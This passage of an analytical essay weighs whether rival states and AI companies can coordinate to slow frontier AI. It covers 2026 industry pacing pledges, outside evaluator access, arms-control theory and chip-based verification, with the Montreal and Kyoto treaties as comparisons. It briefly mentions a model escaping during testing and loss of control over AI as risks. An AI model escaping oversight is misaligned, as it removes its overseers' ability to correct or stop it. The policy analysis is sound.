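- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

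Anthropic immediately committed to only the first step. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also endorsed the call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not prevent a model from escaping during testing. Google's head of AI, Demis Hassabis, was also supportive, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google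 were already discussing a standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

### What became of the promises

The first step is the easiest to check because Anthropic and OpenAI have published terms. The details below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

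| Proposal of September 2026 | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had offices, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with the access its own assessment requires |
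| Limits on pace agreed among companies | Talks, but no known agreement |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | A matter for governments |

The companies at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings but kept the right to make narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, an awkward finding for a company that was promising to slow down.

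OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, and it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord, so some of the pressure came from the government.

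Anthropic also took steps it had not promised in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and described what the company had done voluntarily. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No safety incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models.

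Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would also let regulators extend the wait and block training or deployment of a model that does not meet safety standards.

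Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. It also notes that the company released two new models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. But it accepts that there probably was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An evaluator with full access could settle such questions, but access is still limited.

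### Competition at home and abroad

So a company can slow itself down without a treaty, but the risk of doing so depends on how far behind its competitors are. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a company's lead over its American competitors, but only 12 to 23 per cent of its lead over China. The competitors who could most quickly take advantage of a delay by Anthropic are therefore American, and the same article reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

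This is the trap that two rival governments face, but on a smaller scale and inside one country. If all the leading American companies waited six weeks together, none would lose ground to another, and China would gain six weeks at most. They would not need China's consent, but they might need Washington's help. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output. Within days of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that they based the complaint on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had hoped for an antitrust exemption, whereas Altman said the companies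 could start without one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump, who would have had to support an exemption, called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax.

Governments within a great power do not always agree, however. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) eight days before the first essay, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pace. In November California sued OpenAI for losing control of AI agents. An American state cannot negotiate with China, but it can make carelessness expensive for companies under its jurisdiction.

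Employees have some power over the companies too. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those firms then become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that Anthropic also builds the most powerful models it can, which pushes its competitors to do the same, and that even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

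Companies also invoke the rival state themselves. In ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre and discussed what it would do for national power. In his first essay on pacing he promised that coordination would preserve the American lead, and in the second he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He supports keeping advanced chips from China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States. He may be sincere, and this may also be the only way to get a hearing in Washington. It also suits a company with Chinese competitors. Amodei warns about the danger to humanity and about the rival state in the same essay, so companies are not neutral in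 the rivalry.

The companies can slow down independently only for a short time. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He estimates the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so a slowdown of a year or two would use it up if Chinese companies kept going at the same speed. They might not, because it is easier to catch up with a leader than to take over the lead, and thezvi doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. Amodei proposes coordinating with China while tightening the controls on chips. If the controls work, they give American companies more time, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to doubt the offer. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, described his plan as a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

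## Realist explanations from power, fear and inspection

A Chinese leader might doubt an American offer to slow down just because China could not check whether American companies had kept to it. Realists think problems like this explain the failures that Sears attributed to framing. In their view, governments arm because they cannot trust or inspect one another, and officials then cite national security to justify it. Changing the framing would therefore leave the cause of the failures in place.

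Realists were not responding to Sears when they made this objection to P2 and P3. The closest published version is a comment on Futerman's 2024 summary of Sears's dissertation. The commenter agreed that people underrate the dangers of securitization, but thought Futerman had not justified his claim that presenting AI as a security issue decides the outcome. Military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric.

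The answer affects what people worried about AI should do. If framing is the cause, they should try to change how leaders see the danger. If framing is a symptom, a device that can inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets would help more than speeches about the threat to humanity.

### Anarchy, relative gains and the security dilemma

Realists use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. If a rival breaks an arms treaty, a state cannot go to court as a company could over a broken contract. It has to protect itself, and it may learn of the violation too late. Kenneth Waltz built his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) on this idea.

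Anarchy also gives states a reason to care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with others. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a government may refuse a deal that benefits it if its partner would benefit more, because the partner could turn the difference into power. Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry is strong when only two states matter but weakens as the number grows, since a state that refuses good deals falls behind those that accept them. Advanced AI is currently close to the two-state case. But relative gains hardly matter if everybody dies, so a government that refuses restraint because of relative gains probably doubts the danger or expects to escape it.

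The security dilemma can trap even two states that want only safety, because each can see the other's weapons but not its intentions. Robert Jervis pointed out in 1978 that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

But anarchy is constant, so a realist who wants to explain why the missile talks failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987 needs a cause that changed in between.

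### The inspection trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, suggest that arms control is rare because letting inspectors in is risky. They work in the bargaining theory of war, which treats war and arming as failures to strike a deal, but they start from the same fears as realists.

Arming is expensive, so two rivals would usually do better to agree on the balance of power they expect to end up with and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access. A full explanation would also have to cover why states refuse that access.

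Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Each round runs as follows:

1. The watching state either takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers terms on the issues in dispute.
2. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the terms.
3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to work on a new weapon. The work costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ.
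4. If the work fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ, which is higher if it has inspectors on the spot.

Without a deal, the second state tries to arm, and the first may respond with war or an arms race. A deal without inspectors deters secret cheating only if

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the cheater's expected loss. S is the value the deal saves, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses S if the weapon appears or the other side detects the attempt. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. W is what conflict would be worth to the cheater once it is armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ is the weight it gives to the next round.

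The inequality sets a minimum for τ that rises if the weapon is more decisive or quicker to build. For a state skilled in nuclear technology, a limit of zero warheads needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads matter more when nobody is supposed to have any.

Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn where a base is weak or how few shells a state has. If they learn too much, the inspecting state does better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so there is also a maximum level of inspection that the inspected state can safely allow. A deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum is no higher than this maximum.

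Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterring cheating requires a 60 per cent chance of detecting it, and that inspections giving more than an 80 per cent chance would be unsafe for the inspected state. Inspections that give a 70 per cent chance would satisfy both states. If the sites also house the country's air defences, the safe maximum might fall to 50 per cent, and no level of inspection would work. But a satellite that alone gave a 60 per cent chance would make a deal possible without inspectors.

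One surprising result is that mistrust alone is not enough to prevent agreement. If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the watching state no less able to respond than it would have been without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that detects cheating will respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, disputes this in a paper that cites the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards*. NIPP (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, better sensors would only reveal violations that the government was going to tolerate. NIPP also doubts that hostile states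 will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals.

### How well the trade-off fits the record

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the office that ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

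The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspection, because spies could easily count such large ships. They reached no similar limits on armies or air forces, which they could not have checked without inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspectors exposed the shortage, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

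Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. They also attribute the INF Treaty to a change in the proposed inspections, while some historians stress Gorbachev's beliefs. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. In the second round, it proposed monitoring one missile factory with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

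The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

A weakness in Coe and Vaynman's evidence is that they measure the trade-off by what policy makers believed about it, and a government that dislikes a treaty can always cite secrets it needs to protect. A researcher who calls the trade-off severe whenever talks fail would be reasoning in a circle, as would Sears's followers if they inferred from an arms race which framing had won.

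### Technologies that are hard to inspect

One way to avoid this circular reasoning is to assess a technology before looking at how the negotiations went. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) do this for 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception*. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. They also ask how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would learn beyond whether the state is complying.

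| | Military use easy to recognize | Military use hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles once they had matured | Agreement possible with close inspection: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with little or no inspection: warships | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, space systems since the 1970s |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart by sight, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. But nuclear plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors learn little beyond what they came to check. Anti-satellite weapons are even harder to tell apart from civilian technology, and inspecting them reveals more. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American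 Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that cooperative measures to ease verification could disclose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe claim only that, other things being equal, technology has an effect. Their table would still be a problem for Sears's argument, because it sorts many successes and failures regardless of whether anyone spoke of a threat to humanity.

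### The negotiations of 1946

Both explanations could fit Sears's own case of atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, to prepare a policy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included Oppenheimer. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their conclusion that a ban policed only by inspection offered "no prospect for security".

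The Acheson–Lilienthal report instead proposed an international authority that would control uranium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants itself. A country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the uranium. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the plan would have made a violation easy to recognize.

President Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He chose Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

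Five days after Baruch's speech in June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Its delegates later called the proposed authority a trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable voting majority, according to a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand.

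Neither side changed its position in six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. American forces were rapidly going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so Washington was reluctant to give up the one weapon that offset the Soviet advantage in troops. On 30 December the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy.

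Coe and Vaynman do not examine 1946, and the earliest Cold War document they discuss is a CIA report from 1951. But their model fits the case fairly well. The minimum inspection needed was very high, because even a few secret bombs would have been decisive if nobody else had any. The most inspection the Soviet Union could safely accept was very low, because inspectors searching the country for uranium would have seen factories and railways that American bombers would need to find in a war, and only the United States had atomic bombs.

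Fear of inspectors was probably one obstacle among several. The quarrel over the veto concerned punishment rather than inspection. The Soviet Union also later submitted a plan that included inspection, and complained that the other side then declared inspection useless without international ownership of raw materials.

Historians disagree about how much choice the two governments had. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko come close to the realist view. They argue that the bomb required total cooperation because a partial agreement would protect nobody. They also argue that no two countries were less ready for such cooperation. In their account, Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and Truman found that cooperation would ruin him politically once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies.

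Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, leave more room for choice. They find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, although the support may be "tenuous and cynical". They attribute the failure partly to excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring, which other officials might have handled differently.

The realist account is more convincing about Moscow than about Washington. Even Craig and Radchenko rely on public anger in the American case, and domestic politics is one of Sears's three conditions.

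### Evidence that could separate framing from incentives

Both explanations predict failure in 1946, so that failure is not evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ in cases where only one of the two factors changes.

| Evidence | If incentives matter more | If framing matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection gets easier while leaders still speak of each other as enemies | Agreements follow | Little changes |
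| Leaders start to speak of a shared danger while inspection stays hard | Little changes | Governments make concessions and look for ways to inspect |
| Private papers on why a government rejected a plan | Officials weighed cheating, spying and lost advantage | Officials dismissed the plan before studying how to check it |

The missile talks of 1964 and 1972 seem to match the first row, because satellites improved in between, but relations between the superpowers also improved, which could explain the difference instead. The evidence from 1946 supports Sears more. Inspecting the Soviet Union was about as hard in the autumn of 1945 as it was a year later, yet American willingness to cooperate fell sharply over that year. The difficulty of inspection cannot explain that change, though it may mean that a more willing Truman would have failed anyway.

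Private papers are the most promising evidence, but they need careful reading because an official who already regards the other state as a mortal enemy will find more faults in any inspection plan. It would help to know what engineers with no stake in the treaty thought of the same plan.

### Could rivals verify an agreement on AI?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and write that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Because AI will be built into so many weapons and products, that access could reveal secrets about all of them. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. But other states could then respond only after the damage was done, and a response might be useless after a loss of control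 over AI.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful, largely because their inspectors would check how AI chips are used rather than guess whether a finished system was military. They consider rules on the use of thousands of advanced chips for months at a time, which is what developing a leading model requires. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on producing nuclear bomb material is easier to check than a ban on assembling bombs, because the production plants are large and few.

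A state would have to show that it used its declared chips as it claimed, and that it had no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what they compute;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
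- interviews with staff;
- ordinary espionage.

They try to weaken the trade-off directly. For example, the intercepted data could go to a small group of computers that both sides had physically secured. These computers would check the data against the state's declaration without handing over the model or the code, much as the sensor at the missile factory could recognize a banned missile without revealing the designs of other missiles.

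Much of this equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested under attack. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the methods based on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their study, a working paper without formal peer review, draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but no senior member defected until 1989.

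Inspection would also carry new risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in a data centre could learn about the hardware and its weaknesses. Rivals may also worry about hidden back doors in the verification equipment. Anthropic has shown similar caution within one country. Its agreement with METR gives the evaluators wide access but withholds the model's architecture.

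A rule about chips might also fail to prevent the danger. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state can verifiably obey a technical limit that does not make anyone safer. If researchers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips, a smaller hidden data centre will be enough to build one, and more inspection will be needed.

"Insurmountable" therefore seems too strong for rules on large data centres, though it may be right for military uses of AI. But nobody has yet shown that a hostile state could be held to such rules without exposing too much. Washington may also see little reason to pay for the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that, at least in the short term, the United States might not need international cooperation if it keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around its models.

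### Agreement without a shared framing

Realism allows rivals to agree on limits if they can inspect one another safely, even when each thinks only of its own security. In Coe and Vaynman's model, neither state needs to trust the other or care about humankind. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly for a selfish reason, to contain challenges to their joint dominance. This view is more optimistic than P4, because the national security framing could win without leading to failure.

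However, safe inspection does not by itself give governments a reason to negotiate. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that we need to know why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement.

Constructivists reply that shared ideas shape what states want and fear. Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that anarchy does not by itself make states enemies, and he later observed that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones. On this view, the quantities in Coe and Vaynman's model already depend on framing, because the danger a government sees in letting inspectors in depends on what it thinks the other side would do with the information.

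According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would carry out industrial espionage for the Soviet Union. West Germany was already opening the same plants to inspectors from Euratom, the nuclear agency it shared with its West European partners. The prospect of Soviet inspectors made inspection seem more dangerous.

The INF Treaty gives constructivists further support. The inspection plan changed, but Soviet political leaders also changed their minds about the risk of inspections, even though the missile factories held the same secrets as before. The leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would hardly affect the balance of power.

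A realist can reply that beliefs about a rival are often correct. Saddam feared that the United States would use inspectors against him, and it did. Kinder language from Washington would not have made it safe for him to open his palaces to inspectors while the CIA was working with people who wanted to overthrow him.

A small trial could show which problem is greater for AI. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes. The United States and China could jointly test monitoring devices in a data centre that holds nothing either country considers secret. If the devices worked and engineers on both sides judged them safe, but the governments still refused to use them elsewhere, the difficulty of inspection would no longer be a good explanation for their refusal.

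## Institutionalist explanations from costs, benefits and rules

Even if engineers solved the inspection problem, the United States and China might refuse to limit AI because each would lose more from restraint than it gained. Institutionalists start from this kind of calculation. They agree with realists that states pursue their own interests and that no world government enforces promises, but they think states can create rules that change which choice is in their interest. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane made the standard case that international institutions make agreements easier to negotiate, reveal who is keeping them, and give governments a reputation to protect.

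When a danger crosses borders, institutionalists ask who bears the burden of restraint, who benefits from it, whether others would notice cheating, and whether a country does better inside an agreement than outside it. If these factors determine most outcomes, P3 is wrong about the cause of failure. Nobody has made this argument against Sears by name.

The best evidence for institutionalist explanations comes from two environmental treaties. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Both treaties address gases that come from many countries and stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and no country can solve either problem alone, yet the ozone treaty succeeded and the climate treaty mostly did not.

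### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Americans, who used nearly half of the world's CFCs, soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 their government banned CFCs from most sprays.

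European governments did much less. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. When the United States proposed an international ban on CFC sprays in 1983, it was asking other countries to accept a cost Americans had already paid.

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. This "hole" alarmed the public, and the next year a large scientific assessment concluded that growing use of CFCs would cause heavy losses of ozone. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987 without waiting for complete proof. The panel that gave the most authoritative finding on the hole's cause did not report until 1988.

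DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, at first fought regulation, and an executive told the Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company came out in support of an international freeze. Sunstein finds its reasons for the change unclear. CFCs were not very profitable, and DuPont was making progress on substitutes, which it could sell worldwide if a treaty closed the CFC market. DuPont also warned that if too few countries joined, producers would move to countries outside the treaty.

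Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed about how much to demand until the President's Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs with the benefits. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion. Even if no other country acted, the American benefits would be $1,373 billion. These estimates rest on forecasts of cancer deaths up to the year 2165, and the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But it would have had to overestimate the treaty's benefits about 170-fold for the costs to exceed them.

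The Americans proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998, and later agreements turned this into a complete phase-out.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to rules that made joining attractive. The rules banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers, and more of them as membership grew. The threat was believable because members themselves wanted to stop production from moving abroad, and they never had to carry it out.

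Poorer countries had less to gain. India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to pay the poorer countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 the richer members had paid $2.27 billion into the fund.

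Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves traces in the air, so scientists can detect it without foreign inspectors entering factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

### The Kyoto Protocol

In 1992 the United States accepted a general convention on climate change that contained no binding limits. Three years later the members agreed to negotiate limits for industrialized countries only. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), adopted five months before the Kyoto conference, set two conditions for any agreement. It had to limit developing countries' emissions in the same period, and it could not seriously harm the American economy. The vote was 95 to 0, according to Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*

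The Kyoto Protocol failed the first condition, since it set no limits for China or India, and most senators probably thought it failed the second. It would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level. President Clinton's government signed the treaty but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Sunstein sets out what each treaty offered the United States:

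| | Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 325 |
| American benefit if only the United States acts | 1,373 | 0 |
| American benefit if the treaty takes effect | 3,575 | 12 |

He takes the Kyoto figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. Their estimates of the American cost ran from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emissions permits, and even the lowest was more than seven times the benefit.

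Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, so their figures cannot explain a vote in 1997. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense of the balance. Estimates at the time differed widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household.

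In a response published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw objected that the article downplays important differences between the two problems and relies on an unreliable method. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, also viewed the treaty more favorably, finding that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cheaply. But the contrast for the United States would hold even if the estimates were far off. Montreal's benefits would still be 17 times its cost if they were a tenth of the estimate, and Kyoto's would still be less than half its cost if they were ten times the estimate.

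Kyoto also gave countries little reason to join or comply. It had no trade restrictions, and its limits lasted only five years. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could in effect set its own penalty by holding out for a generous limit in that period. Canada was about 30 per cent above its target in 2005, and in 2011 it announced that it would leave. Russia had a better reason to join. Its economy had shrunk so much that its emissions were already 30 per cent below its limit, and it could sell the difference.

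### How much rivalry explains

Great-power rivalry explains little of this contrast. The Soviet Union joined the ozone treaty during the Cold War, after negotiators added a clause that let it finish building factories already in its five-year plan. Kyoto ran into trouble in the 1990s, when the United States was the only superpower. In both negotiations, the main dispute among rich countries was between the United States and its European allies. Britain resisted limits on CFCs and later championed limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse.

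China's exemption helped turn the Senate against Kyoto, but the Senate's resolution also named Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea. The senators complained about jobs, trade and energy prices. They worried about relative gains in business and said nothing about military power.

An amendment to the Montreal Protocol provides a harder test, because China and the United States both accepted its binding limits when their relations were as bad as they had been for decades. In Kigali in 2016, members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators but strongly warm the climate. China accepted the amendment in June 2021. The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, seven weeks after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan and China suspended climate talks with Washington in protest. American chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and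 the amendment will restrict trade with countries that stay out.

The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Climate Action in the Age of Great Power Rivalry* concludes that rivalry generally makes climate policy harder, especially when governments protect their own clean-energy industries, although it occasionally helps. Rivalry may explain some recent difficulties, but climate policy had stalled long before them.

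Sears's defenders can reply, with good reason, that the ozone case may show only that the rivalry thesis applies where power is at stake. CFCs were cheap to replace, and giving them up did not put any state at the mercy of another. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable". HFCs were also fairly cheap to replace.

Narrowing the thesis this way is reasonable, but it removes some of the supporting evidence. If ozone does not count because little power was at stake, then global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss probably do not count either, and these are three of Sears's six failures. A defender could keep the climate cases by arguing that cheap energy is a source of national power, but would then need evidence that American officials in 1997 feared a rival state. The Senate's resolution does not provide that evidence.

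### Where advanced AI falls

AI resembles ozone more than climate in who gains from restraint. Sunstein points out that agreement is easiest when the countries that cause a problem also suffer most from it. He cites estimates that 2.5 °C of warming would cost India 4.9 per cent of its national income, but would cost the United States and China, the two largest emitters, less than half a per cent each. Loss of control over AI would endanger Americans and Chinese as much as anyone else, so a leader who cared only about her own citizens could want restraint, as with nuclear winter. This counts against P2. But she would first have to believe in the danger, and nobody can measure it as scientists measured the ozone over Antarctica.

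Governments would seem to give up much more by restraining AI than by restricting CFCs, and this is the best support for P3. DuPont could sell another chemical in place of CFCs, but no AI company can offer a government a substitute for superintelligence with the same military and economic value. Safety research might reduce what governments would have to give up. A company that found a safe way to build equally capable systems would have the same reason DuPont had to want a rule requiring its competitors to build safely too.

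P1 needs a qualification, because DuPont's warning about production moving abroad also applies to AI. An agreement would be worthless without the United States and China, but if those two countries limited large training runs, companies could try to build data centres elsewhere. Smaller states would need a reason to join, and they could ask for something in return, as India and China did over CFCs.

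The Montreal Protocol is not a direct test of P4, although it seems to contradict it, because a calculation about American lives and money led to adequate action. Sears's national security framing means fear of a rival, which is narrower than national self-interest, and the United States did not act on ozone out of fear of the Soviet Union.

P5 then depends largely on how much restraint would cost. Consider again the leader for whom the risk of catastrophe is ten per cent if both states press on, nine if one holds back and one if both do. Suppose the rival's leader is in the same position. What an institution would have to do depends on how bad she thinks falling behind would be, measured in percentage points of risk:

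| Her cost of holding back | What she does without an agreement | What an institution must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 point | Holds back | Nothing |
| 1 to 8 points | Holds back if she is confident enough that the rival will | Evidence that the rival is complying |
| 8 to 9 points | Presses on, although both leaders would prefer that both held back | A penalty for breaking the agreement |
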